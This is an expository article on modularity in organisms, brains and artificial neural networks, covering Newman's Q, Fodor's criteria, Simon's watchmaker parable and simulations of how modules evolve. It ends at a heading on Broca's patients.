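# Modularity in Complex Systems and the Brain as a Model for Neural Network Structure

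## What modularity means in organisms, brains and artificial networks

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that interact little with one another or that do different jobs. Engineers use the word for machines and software with replaceable components, biologists for organs, cells and groups of genes, and neuroscientists for areas of the brain. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained artificial neural networks, also use the concept to ask whether these networks contain anything comparable to brain regions, and whether engineers should build networks that do.

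The question arises because no programmer decides what each part of these networks does. An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, often billions in a language model, and a training procedure adjusts those numbers little by little until the outputs are good. Neuroscientists face a similar problem with the brain, and one of their oldest approaches has been to assign functions to regions. The textbook example is Broca's and Wernicke's areas, two parts of the cortex long associated with language.

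The Laboratory for Systems Medicine, a research group that keeps a reading list on modularity, says the hypothesis that biological systems are modular is widely accepted. It adds that the field has no consensus on what a module is, whether modules are structural, dynamical or both, or what an organism gains from having them.

### Modules at several scales

Whether something is modular depends on the scale at which it is described. A ribosome, the complex of protein and RNA that builds a cell's proteins, is a module of the cell in the sense that it does one job. But *Evolution of Modularity* (Wentworth, 2019), a forum post based on a chapter of Uri Alon's systems biology textbook, uses the ribosome as an example of something that is not modular, because most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. The machinery bacteria use to steer towards food is modular both as a part of the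 cell and internally. It has separate components for sensing, processing and motion, and biologists can swap the receptor circuits to make a bacterium follow a different chemical.

Limbs are modules of development. In another of Wentworth's examples, biologists can make a fly grow legs in place of antennae by manipulating specific genes. The instructions for building a leg evidently form a unit that can work elsewhere on the body.

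A well-studied example in the brain is the pair of pathways that carry visual information forward from the back of the cortex. The neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes describe them in a comment published with *Branch Specialization* (Voss and colleagues, 2021), an article on artificial vision networks. Activity in the ventral stream enables an animal to identify objects, while activity in the dorsal stream represents where the objects are. The neurons of the two pathways look similar under a microscope, but researchers record different activity from them, so an anatomist could miss the specialisation.

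Modules can also contain smaller modules. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, describes this hierarchy in vertebrates, from organ systems through organs, tissues, cells and organelles to proteins and their amino acids. The parts at each level often have specialised functions. Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012), in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, review similar patterns in protein structure, genetics and biological networks. Herbert Simon used the term near-decomposability for systems whose parts behave almost independently in the short run.

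### Structural and functional modularity

These examples mix two ideas that Béna and Goodman (2025) separate in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's connections fall into dense groups with few links between them. Functional modularity is the degree to which different functions depend on different parts, so that damage can impair one function and spare another. These parts need not coincide with the dense groups. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), an interpretability paper on networks trained by reward, describes structural modularity in the same way and treats functional modularity as a further property of interest.

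Many general descriptions don't separate structural modularity from functional modularity. Salatiello defines a modular system by its connections, which are strong within subsystems and weak between them, then adds that the modules are typically specialised and largely autonomous. That addition is an empirical claim, since a tightly connected group of neurons might contribute a little to everything the brain does, and a function might depend on neurons scattered across many groups. A functional module also doesn't have to be in one place. Immune cells travel all over the body but have a distinct job, and a person can lose much of that defence and still digest food normally.

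### Newman's Q

Researchers usually measure structural modularity with a score called Q, which applies to any network of nodes (points) joined by edges (lines). In *Modularity and community structure in networks* (2006), the physicist M. E. J. Newman introduces Q by first describing a method that fails, which is to split a network into two groups with as few edges as possible between them. Putting every node in one group leaves no edges between groups, but that split is useless. If the rules forbid it, the split with the fewest edges between groups often separates a single node from all the others.

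Newman's remedy is to compare the count of edges with chance. A good division has more edges inside the groups than one would expect if the edges had fallen at random. Q is therefore the share of edges inside groups minus the share expected by chance. As *Community detection in networks* (2016) explains, using shares rather than raw counts is only a convention, but it makes networks of different sizes easier to compare. *Fuzzy Overlapping Community Quality Metrics* (2015) gives a form that adds up one group at a time, which in slightly simpler notation is:

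Q = Σ [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. The number of edges in the whole network is m, and L is the number of edges with both ends inside the group. A node's degree is the number of edges that meet at it, and d is the total of the degrees in the group. The first term is the actual share of the network's edges that lie inside the group. The second is the share expected if every edge were cut in the middle and the loose ends rejoined at random, so that each node kept its degree. The group holds d of the 2m loose ends, so a given end of a random edge is in the group with probability d/2m, and both ends are with probability (d/2m)².

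Take two triangles joined by one edge. The network has six nodes and seven edges, three in each triangle and one bridge. Treat each triangle as a group. Then L is 3 and m is 7, so each group contains 3/7 of the edges. Two corners of each triangle have degree 2 and the corner at the bridge has degree 3, which makes d equal to 7. The chance term is (7/14)², or 1/4. Adding the two groups gives

Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 5/14, or about 0.36.

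Other divisions of the same network have a lower Q. With all six nodes in a single group, every edge is inside it, but chance predicts the same, so Q is 1 − 1 = 0. Another division breaks up both triangles, putting the two outer corners of one and one outer corner of the other in the first group and the remaining three nodes in the second. It has three edges inside groups and a Q of about −0.08.

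Q is thus a property of a division, so researchers score a network by looking for the division with the highest Q. Large networks have too many possible divisions to try them all, so researchers use approximate methods. Newman's method can also show that no division beats chance, in which case he calls the network indivisible. He tested it on a record of friendships in an American karate club that split in two after a quarrel in the 1970s. Using only the friendships, the method reproduced the actual split exactly. Structure matched behaviour in this case, but a club that splits along lines of friendship is an especially favourable test.

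To apply such a score to an artificial network, researchers first turn the network into a graph. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) makes each neuron a node and weights the edge between two neurons by the strength of their connection, ignoring its sign. This graph leaves out the network's inputs and the activity they cause, so a score computed from it can reveal densely connected groups but not what those groups do.

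### Fodor's mental modules

Philosophers and psychologists often use a stricter notion of modularity, from Jerry Fodor's book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Béna and Goodman work with four criteria from a later refinement of his account. The chief ones are domain specificity and information encapsulation. A module is domain-specific if it responds to and operates on only certain types of input. It is encapsulated if it has restricted access to information outside its own state. The third criterion is that a module carries out only part of a more complex function. The fourth, which Béna and Goodman call separate modifiability, is that damage to one module does not affect how another works.

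Visual illusions are the standard illustration of encapsulation. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A viewer who has just measured the lines still sees one as longer, because the process that produces the visual impression does not use the viewer's knowledge that they are equal.

A cluster in a graph need not have any of these properties. In the two-triangle example, Q depends on how many edges there are and where they run, so it is the same whether the single bridge carries little information or everything that one triangle computes. A cluster may also respond to many kinds of input. Conversely, a thinly connected set of neurons spread across a whole network could satisfy Fodor's criteria if it handled only one kind of input and used no other information. Interpretability researchers usually use a looser standard than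 Fodor's. They look for a part that does an identifiable job, whether or not it is isolated from the rest of the network.

The criteria also require different kinds of evidence. Béna and Goodman connect domain specificity with recordings of brain activity, which can show that an area responds to one kind of input and not to others. They are wary of relying on recordings alone, and borrow Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson's comparison with an image of a car's speedometer, which shows the car's speed but very little about what makes it move. They connect separate modifiability with lesions, or damage to part of a brain. The most informative pattern of damage is a double dissociation, in which damage to part A impairs function 1 but not function 2, while damage to part B does the reverse. They call lesion analysis possibly the most authoritative method for studying the brain's functional organisation,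 but also cite work in which inferences from single lesions, including double dissociations, proved unreliable.

### Robustness, redundancy and degeneracy

Biologists often discuss modularity together with robustness, a system's capacity to keep working when parts fail or conditions change. A mammal that keeps its body temperature steady through a cold night and a hot afternoon is robust in this sense.

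One source of robustness is redundancy, in which identical parts back each other up. For example, a person who loses one kidney can live with the other. Another is degeneracy, in which different parts can do the same job. Some cancer drugs block the EGF receptor, a protein on the cell surface that passes on growth signals. Tumours can escape these drugs when other receptors, which differ in structure but partly overlap in function, become active and pass on a similar signal. Identical copies of the EGF receptor would not help the tumour, because the drug would block them too.

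Modularity also contains failures. Salatiello argues that modules able to work without constant coordination limit the effects of a local failure, and Béna and Goodman regard modularity combined with redundancy as the basis of a very robust design. Modularity alone is not enough, since the heart is as clear a module as the body has, but its failure is fatal because it has no backup.

Backup also makes the effects of damage harder to interpret. If a researcher disables a part and the animal behaves as before, the part may have had no role in the behaviour, or another part may have taken over. Researchers who damage an artificial network to find out how it works face the same ambiguity.

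### The parts of an artificial network

The smallest element of an artificial network is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function to produce its output, called its activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training largely means adjusting the weights.

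Most large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each word or piece of a word as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention brings in information from elsewhere in the text through several "heads" that work in parallel. The feed-forward part then processes the vector at each position separately, through a wide layer of units. The model adds each part's output to its input, so earlier results remain available to later blocks. According to *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* (2022), OPT-125M, a Meta model far smaller than those in commercial use, uses vectors of 768 numbers and has 12 blocks. Each block has 12 attention heads and a feed-forward layer of 3,072 units, which gives the model 144 heads and 36,864 feed-forward units in total.

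Designers set these divisions before training. Salatiello counts a stack of layers as a modular structure, but a network built this way will not necessarily handle grammar in one layer and arithmetic in another. Even single units can be hard to label, because a network may represent more features than it has dimensions (superposition), and its units then respond to several unrelated things. A functional module might therefore be a subspace, a set of directions in a layer's activations that is spread over many units, rather than a distinct group of units.

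To find out what part of a network contributes, researchers ablate it. They set its activations to zero, or replace them with a neutral value such as the average, and measure what the network can no longer do. Ablation is the artificial counterpart of a lesion, but it is far more convenient because the experimenter can choose exactly what to disable and restore it afterwards. Béna and Goodman add that researchers can both ablate a network and record all its activity, which is very hard to do in the same living brain.

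### The argument from analogy

Why should anyone expect to find modules in a trained network? The reasoning, which different authors have put forward in pieces, goes roughly like this:

1. Systems that evolved, from cells to brains, are modular.
2. General pressures made them so, and not something peculiar to living matter. The leading candidates are environments that pose the same sub-problems in changing combinations, and the cost of building and running connections.
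3. Training puts artificial networks under similar pressures.
4. Trained networks should therefore contain modules.
5. Modules would make the networks easier to understand, since researchers could study them one at a time.

According to Wentworth, "modularity in the system evolves to match modularity in the environment". An animal that moves to a new habitat may meet different food while the air stays the same, so it benefits from a digestive system that can change without disturbing the lungs. A ribosome's task hardly varies, and ribosomes are correspondingly hard to divide into parts with separate jobs. Wentworth says he has seen only qualitative evidence for this account of natural evolution. He also reports that genetic algorithms, programs that imitate evolution by mutation and selection, typically produce tangled designs with no modules. Selection alone is evidently not enough, so the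 argument depends on artificial networks facing the right kind of pressure. In 2022 Wentworth mentored a project on this problem. *Selection Theorems* (Callum McDougall, 2022) describes the project as research into how to measure modularity and which factors select for it in learned systems.

Filan and colleagues argue that modularity makes a system easier to understand, because an analyst can inspect the function of each module and combine the results into an account of the whole. In many of their experiments, they prune the network, deleting up to 90 per cent of the weights during the last stage of training, because pressure to minimise connections plausibly causes modularity in living systems. Ordinary training does not necessarily apply this pressure.

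Others rely more on the comparison with anatomy. Voss and colleagues ask whether an artificial network has a "heart", a "respiratory system" or a "brain region". They are tempted to compare the specialised branches of vision networks with the visual cortex and with Broca's and Wernicke's areas, but they hesitate to claim a parallel and note that they are not neuroscientists. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* starts from the observation that modules are ubiquitous in biology and tests the hypothesis that networks become more modular as they grow. Thane Ruthenis (2022) makes the boldest claim in *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, arguing that machine-learning models, like all software, must consist of specialised modules. One commenter, who had spent five years reading the source code of a database engine, doubted that this was true even of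 software.

AI safety researchers are drawn to the last step. *Modularity*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, states that the more modular a system is, the better the chances of understanding its cognition in terms of high-level abstractions. Salatiello argues that engineers should deliberately make networks modular and take guidance from the brain on what the modules should specialise in. That proposal could be sound even if ordinary training produced no modules, because it rests on the benefits of modularity.

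The argument also uses both senses of "module" without distinguishing them. A penalty on connections acts on wiring, so it would most directly produce structural modularity. But understanding a network part by part requires functional modularity, because a dense cluster that contributes to every task is no easier to interpret than the network around it. Even if every step about evolution and training is correct, the argument still needs evidence that different clusters in a trained network's wiring handle different tasks.

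## Theories and simulations of how modularity arises and protects a system

Whether to expect modules in artificial networks depends on what produces modules. Researchers have proposed several causes but have not settled on one. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, a paper on simulated evolution, sorts the explanations into two classes. Either modularity brings a direct advantage, such as stability, robustness or faster adaptation, or it is a side effect of another process, such as gene duplication. Training might reproduce only some of these causes.

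### The two watchmakers

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, made an early and influential argument in *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962). He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever a watchmaker puts down an unfinished assembly, it falls to pieces. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so he loses all his work on that watch when he is interrupted. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. Each watch takes 111 assemblies (100 + 10 + 1), but an interruption undoes only the one in progress.

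Simon assumed a 1% chance of interruption at each step and estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. This estimate is about twice the correct value. In *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for a computer engineering course at MIT, Saltzer (1996) credits Nancy Lynch with pointing out the error and gives a correct calculation based on an analysis by Tom Leighton.

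Let p be the chance of an interruption at each step. Adding one more part takes 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and before each try the watchmaker must have all the earlier parts in place. If S(k) is the expected number of steps to assemble k parts, then S(k) = (1 + S(k − 1)) / (1 − p), with S(0) = 0. For an assembly of N parts this gives

S(N) = ((1 − p)^−N − 1) / p.

With p = 0.01, Tempus needs (0.99^−1000 − 1)/0.01, or about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs about 10.57 steps for each assembly of ten, or about 1,174 steps for the 111 assemblies in a watch. Tempus therefore needs about 1,973 times as many steps as Hora.

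Simon mistakenly compared the work lost in each interruption, which is about 100 parts for Tempus and 5 for Hora. Most of Hora's attempts succeed, and a successful attempt takes ten steps, so her average attempt is about 9.6 steps long. Using 5 roughly doubles the ratio of Tempus's figure to hers.

The advantage also depends heavily on the rate of interruptions. If the chance of interruption is 1 in 10,000 per step, the same formula gives Tempus about 1,052 steps and Hora about 1,111, so Tempus is slightly faster. Joining subassemblies takes Hora extra steps, which save time overall only if interruptions are common enough.

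Simon told his readers not to take the numbers seriously as estimates for biology. He concluded that complex forms evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms, and that this explains why so many complex systems in nature consist of parts within parts. His second example was a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who has to find the whole combination at once will need about fifty billion billion tries on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting.

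The parable describes how something gets built from scratch, but it does not explain why a working organism would stay modular, since later changes could connect its parts in many ways. Saltzer also observes that Simon gives no arguments against hierarchy, though a hierarchical design may need more components and the right hierarchy can be very hard to find among many plausible wrong ones.

### Near-decomposability

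Simon also defined partial independence precisely. He asks the reader to imagine a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

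A small version of the building, with two rooms of two cubicles each, shows where the two timescales come from. Suppose heat flows between the cubicles of a room at a rate of 1 per hour for each degree of difference, and between facing cubicles across the wall at a rate of 0.01. The temperature difference between two cubicles in a room then halves in about 21 minutes, while the difference between the rooms takes about 35 hours.

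Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run, the others affect it only in an aggregate way. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to predict how the building will cool or warm. An analyst can study a room's short-run behavior on its own, then represent the room by a single number when studying the building. Interpretability researchers would like to find this property in neural networks.

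Few imaginable systems have this property, but Simon thought it was common in nature. *The architecture of complexity*, an introduction to a reprint of his paper, points out that real systems also have connections that cut across the hierarchy, and that Simon hoped these would matter less. That hope is harder to sustain for brains. Simon noted that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances, which makes closeness in space a poorer guide to which parts belong together.

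### Limiting the side effects of mutations

Evolution modifies organisms that already work, and many genes affect more than one trait. In *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (1996), the biologists Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg argued that modularity helps by confining the effects of most mutations to traits that serve the same function.

Suppose a mutation that improves one trait has a 10% chance of harming each other trait it affects. If it affects 20 others, the chance that it harms none of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If it affects only three, as in a modular organism, the chance is about 73%. The modular organism can therefore use many more of the mutations that improve a trait.

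This benefit lies in the future, but natural selection favours organisms that have more offspring now, and being easy to improve later does not obviously help with that. Wagner and Altenberg answered that selection often pushes one trait in a new direction while holding the others where they are. Genetic changes that separate that trait from the rest then bring an immediate advantage. Researchers still dispute how often this happens and whether it is strong enough to account for the modularity of living things.

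### Goals that change but share subgoals

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modularity comes from environments where the same sub-problems recur in new combinations. They called this condition modularly varying goals and tested the idea on two kinds of simulated system.

One population consisted of logic circuits that had to compute whether inputs X and Y differed and whether inputs Z and W differed, then combine the two answers. The goal alternated every 20 generations between "both pairs differ" and "at least one pair differs". The other population consisted of tiny neural networks that had to detect certain patterns on the left and right halves of an artificial retina four pixels wide and two high. Their goal alternated between "left and right" and "left or right". In the control condition, the goal stayed the same.

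Networks that evolved towards a constant goal were mostly non-modular. When goals alternated, networks evolved modules that matched the subgoals, and after each switch they needed to rewire only the connections between modules. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, add that even a network that starts out modular soon loses its modularity under a constant goal, because it gains connections that improve its fitness.

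Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later explained the effect mathematically in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009). For example, suppose a system has two inputs, x and y, and produces the output ax + by. In one environment, x and y are both 1 and the output should be 1, so a + b must equal 1. Setting a and b to 0.5 would work, and would mix the inputs. In another environment, x is 1, y is −1 and the output should still be 1, so a − b must equal 1. Each environment alone allows many solutions that mix the inputs, but the only solution that works in both is a = 1 and b = 0, which ignores y.

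The evidence for the effect is mixed. A team that Wentworth mentored at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, tried to replicate the retina experiment and described the attempt in a post called *Introduction*. Its networks remained non-modular under both fixed and alternating goals, across many mutation rates, population sizes and selection methods. The team said the replication had mostly, rather than wholly, failed because it used a simpler way of choosing parents than Kashtan and Alon and did not try the logic circuits. Its main suggestion was that repeating the same switch may reward a non-modular network that happens to handle that switch well, so new combinations of the same subgoals, never repeated, would be a better test. However, *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) reports that alternating goals did produce modular networks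 on the same retina task, provided the goals changed fast enough.

Evidence from nature is also contested. Parter and colleagues compared the metabolic networks of bacteria, the webs of chemical reactions that keep a cell alive, and found that species from more variable environments had more modular networks. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* re-examined the question with more complete reaction data and could not confirm the link. The theory also requires a particular kind of environmental change, in which the sub-problems stay the same but are rearranged, and nobody knows how common that is.

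Variation across space might have the same effect as variation over time. In the simulations in *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments*, populations lived in separate places whose goals shared subgoals. At first, they evolved non-modular networks specialised for their own place. Modular networks became common once local populations were made to die out from time to time, because immigrants with separate modules could adapt quickly to an empty site.

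### The cost of connections

Connections in a brain take up space, use energy, and take time to carry signals. Clune and colleagues tested whether selection for using less space, energy and time produces modularity even when the environment never changes.

They used the eight-pixel retina again. Each network received all 256 possible patterns and had to classify each by whether it had an object on both the left and the right. Networks had up to 14 units in three hidden layers (the layers between input and output). Mutations added or removed connections and changed their strengths. A population of 1,000 evolved for 25,000 generations, and the researchers repeated every condition 50 times. In one condition, selection depended on performance alone. In the other, it also favoured networks with less wiring, measured as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Performance mattered more,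 since wiring entered into selection only 25% of the time.

| Median result, or share of trials | Performance alone | Performance and wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Left and right inputs fall in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Separate units solve the left and right sub-problems perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
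| Generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

The adaptation test used only networks that had already reached perfect performance, so a worse start can't explain why the networks without a wiring cost adapted more slowly. Getting 50 perfect "and" networks took 110 trials with the wiring cost and 320 without it.

Several controls rule out simpler explanations. Replacing the wiring cost with a random number did not produce the gains, so they did not come merely from having a second objective. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results. The effect also persisted when the researchers shuffled the positions of the inputs so that the left and right pixels were no longer grouped in space. In another control, mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them, but the networks became neither sparser nor more modular, so selection against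 connections was evidently needed.

Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at each combination of wiring cost and modularity. They found perfect networks at almost every combination, including those with low modularity, so selection for performance alone does not favor modular networks. The perfect networks with the lowest wiring cost, however, are modular, so selection for lower wiring cost leads to modularity. Faster adaptation is a by-product, and once networks adapt faster, selection for adaptability might increase modularity further. When the researchers combined the wiring cost with alternating goals, the networks were more modular than with the cost alone.

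On a control task that required information from all eight pixels together, and so could not be divided, networks with a wiring cost still had a higher Q than networks without one, though lower than on the divisible task. A cost on connections can therefore produce structural modularity even when there are no sub-problems for the modules to solve. Even on the divisible task, the split into left and right appeared in only a little over half the trials.

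The theory fits some parts of biology better than others. Clune and colleagues cite evidence that nervous systems and blood vessels keep their total length low, but they leave it to future work to show that similar costs exist inside cells, where genes and proteins interact without wires. Their networks are also very small, with at most 23 units, including inputs and output.

### Interference between tasks

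A network may also divide into modules because its tasks interfere with each other, even if wiring is not penalized and the environment does not change.

The effect is easiest to see in networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method for modern AI systems. This method calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the network's error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Suppose a network has to recognise an object's shape and location, and both tasks use the same weight. A small increase in this weight raises the shape error at a rate of 3 and lowers the location error at a rate of 2. If training lowers the weight by 0.1, the shape error falls by about 0.3 but the location error rises by about 0.2, so progress on one task undoes part of the progress on the other.

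More generally, let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two tasks, each a list with one rate for every weight. A step of size η that improves task 1 changes the error on task 2 by about −η(g₁ · g₂), where the dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If the dot product is negative, the tasks interfere. If the tasks share no weights, the dot product is zero and neither task disturbs the other.

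Jay Rueckl, Kyle Cave and Stephen Kosslyn tested this in 1989, with the brain's separate pathways for object identity and location in mind. Their networks had to identify which of nine shapes appeared on a 5-by-5 grid and in which of nine positions. The networks learned better when their 18 hidden units were divided between the tasks than when all the units served both, and the best division gave 14 units to shape and 4 to location. John Bullinaria (2001) later used simulated evolution to set the division on similar tasks and found that the advantage of splitting depended on the details of the learning method. The 1989 experiment shows only that a division can help, because the experimenters imposed it. A network that would benefit from being divided will not necessarily divide on its own.

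Biologists have found a comparable effect in simulated gene networks. Every cell in an animal carries the same genes, but liver cells and skin cells need different genes to be active. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, selected for networks that produced new patterns of gene activity while preserving old ones. Modularity evolved because it kept the patterns from interfering with one another. This mechanism, unlike Kashtan and Alon's, works in a constant environment, because a single set of genes has to produce several patterns under different conditions. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* reports the same effect. After selection for a second pattern, a normalised modularity score rose from about −0.16 to 2.46, and the rise was larger in networks that started with fewer connections.

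The result does not hold for every model. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated hosts whose target pattern alternated as they evolved against parasites. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the pattern had to change. The hosts faced the targets one at a time, and their networks became so sensitive to mutation that they could jump quickly from one pattern to the next, which let them adapt fast without modules.

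A network can also avoid interference without dividing its units into separate groups. The dot product can be zero even when both tasks use all the same weights, if the helpful and harmful effects cancel out, and a network with very many weights has many ways to achieve this. Tasks might then occupy different subspaces of the same layer, which would make the network functionally modular without corresponding modules in its wiring.

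### Modules from local interactions and smooth gradients

All the accounts so far involve selection or learning. Mikail Khona, Sarthak Chandra and Ila Fiete (2025), in *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients*, describe how modules could form during development without either. (A gradient here is a property that changes gradually across a tissue, and has nothing to do with gradient descent.)

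The main example is the grid cells of mammals, neurons that become active at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. The spacing increases along a strip of cortex in a few sudden jumps, while many other properties of the cells vary smoothly. Cells with the same spacing form a module.

The model combines two kinds of interaction between neighbouring neurons. The first has the same reach everywhere and makes a few spacings stable. The reach of the second increases gradually along the strip, so the spacing it favours does too. At each point, the neurons settle on whichever stable spacing the second interaction favours most. Khona and colleagues call this process peak selection. Similarly, a number that rises smoothly from 1 to 4 rises in steps when rounded to the nearest whole number, and each step corresponds to a module. The model predicts that the spacings of neighbouring modules have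 ratios close to those of consecutive whole numbers, such as 3:2 or 4:3, and the researchers report a close match with recordings from animals.

Peak selection shows that sharp boundaries in a brain aren't necessarily evidence of separate genetic instructions or selection for modularity. But grid modules all do the same kind of work at different scales, so the model explains why a tissue divides into regions much better than it explains why one region would handle language and another faces.

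### How modularity contains damage

However modules arise, they can limit the damage when something breaks. In Simon's building, a heater stuck on in one cubicle soon overheats the rest of that room, but the other rooms warm up slowly, and someone may have time to switch the heater off. Weak connections between modules delay and weaken a disturbance in the same way. In *Biological robustness*, Hiroaki Kitano (2004) lists this containment as one of the main ways living systems stay robust, along with feedback control, backup mechanisms and the separation of important functions from low-level noise.

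But a failure contained in one module can still harm the whole system, and how much depends on how the system uses that module's output. In the retina task, suppose damage stops a network's left module from detecting any objects, while the right module still works perfectly. If the goal is "left and right", the network now always answers no, so it is wrong whenever there are objects on both sides. If the goal is "left or right", it is still correct whenever there is an object on the right.

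Backup modules can greatly reduce a system's risk of failure. If a system has ten essential modules, each with a 99% chance of surviving some period, the whole system survives with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. If every module has an identical spare, so that a function fails only when both copies do, the probability rises to about 99.9%.

This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Identical copies often don't, as the EGF receptor illustrates, and degeneracy then protects better. Kitano's engineering example is the flight control of an airliner, where several computers of different designs do the same job, so a design error in one is unlikely to affect them all. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, found degeneracy at every level of biology they examined, from the genetic code, in which different triplets of DNA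 letters stand for the same amino acid, to the connections of the brain. They also argued that natural selection both needs degeneracy and produces it. Different parts that overlap in one function can differ in others, which gives selection variation to act on that identical copies lack.

The same overlap blurs the boundaries between modules. A part that can stand in for another usually has a function of its own, so losing it may have small effects on several functions rather than a large effect on one. The more degenerate a brain or network is, the less clearly damage to its parts will show which functions they perform.

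The effect of losing a part also depends on its place in the network. In the two triangles joined by a bridge, removing an outer corner leaves the other five nodes connected, but removing a corner at the bridge cuts two nodes off from the other three. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási found a similar contrast in large simulated networks with a few highly connected hubs. The average distance between nodes barely changed when 5% of the nodes failed at random, but doubled when the 5% with the most connections failed. Modular systems often depend on such hubs to combine the results of their modules. In the retina network, losing the final unit makes both modules useless even though neither is damaged.

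Modularity can make an injury worse for the function it hits. If a non-modular network spreads every function over all its units, losing a tenth of them may make it slightly worse at everything. In a modular network, the same loss may abolish one function and leave the rest intact if it falls on a single module. Which outcome is better depends on whether the organism can do without the lost function.

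### Which causes apply to gradient descent?

Most of the simulations above imitate evolution. Artificial networks learn by gradient descent, and their weights have no length and use up no food.

The wiring cost is therefore the cause most clearly missing from training. A standard layer connects every unit to every unit of the next, with no penalty for using a connection. Many training procedures do include regularisation, which discourages needlessly complicated solutions. *regularization causes modularity causes generalization*, a forum post that its author marks as exploratory, argues that such methods make networks modular and that modularity helps them deal with new data. Weight decay, a common method, does penalise large weights, but it usually penalises the square of each weight, which is a poor substitute for a wiring cost. If two units carry the same signal, a single weight of 1 has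 a penalty of 1, while two weights of 0.5 have a total penalty of 0.5. Weight decay thus favours two weak connections over one strong one, and it takes no account of distance. Dropout, another common method, silences random units during training. This might discourage reliance on distant parts of the network, but it might equally encourage extra connections as backups. Researchers who want the effect that Clune and colleagues found have had to add a wiring cost to training themselves, as in brain-inspired modular training.

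Changing goals have a partial counterpart in language model training. Each step uses a different batch of examples, and the AI Safety Camp team asks whether this amounts to a varying goal. Text does combine the same sub-problems in many ways, since recipes and court rulings use the same grammar. But a language model doesn't relearn its task after every batch. Training has to produce one set of weights that works for all batches, which is closer to Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's conditions than to Kashtan and Alon's. Adapting a trained model to a succession of new tasks would be closer to Kashtan and Alon's.

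Simon's argument applies poorly to neural networks trained by gradient descent. A half-trained network keeps its progress when training pauses, and gradient descent gives every weight its own signal, much as each dial on the faulty safe has its own click. The comparison isn't exact, because a click means that a dial is right whatever the others do, whereas the best value of a weight depends on the other weights. But gradient descent can improve a tangled network of billions of weights far faster than blind trial and error could, so much of the advantage that modularity gives evolution may not be needed. Modularity also limits the side effects of mutations, but training may not need this either, because the gradient for each weight already includes that weight's effects on everything the network does.

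*Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares simulated mutations that add a random number to a connection's strength with mutations that multiply the strength by a random number. When the goals were modular, multiplication led to modular networks and addition did not. Multiplying a connection that is already close to zero leaves it close to zero, so weak connections stay weak, while addition soon makes them strong again. The paper argues that real mutations are more like multiplication. Gradient descent may lack this cause of modularity, because it adds a number to each weight at every step. In a network with several layers, though, the size of that number is proportional to the strength of later connections, so gradient descent also works partly like multiplication.

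Khona and colleagues' mechanism requires units to have neighbours, but the units in an ordinary neural network layer don't have any. Their order is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes.

Interference is the cause that carries over most directly, because it arises from gradient descent. It could also explain why researchers have reported modular organisation in large language models that were not penalised for their wiring. But it acts only where tasks conflict. When tasks have something in common, the dot product of their gradients is positive, each task speeds up learning of the other, and training favours shared weights. Two languages with similar grammar, for example, might well use many of the same weights. The expected result is a mixture of shared and separate parts. The separate parts may be distributed over many units,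 in which case a score like Q would miss them.

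## Brain damage and the classic map of language

Theories of how modules arise do not establish which functions a particular brain keeps separate. Physicians first studied this question for language in people who had lost some of their language ability through brain damage. Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke examined such patients in the 1860s and 1870s, and their successors drew a map with one area for producing speech and another for understanding it. Later studies of damaged brains support the idea that language depends on particular parts of the brain, but they contradict much of the map.

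### Broca's patients

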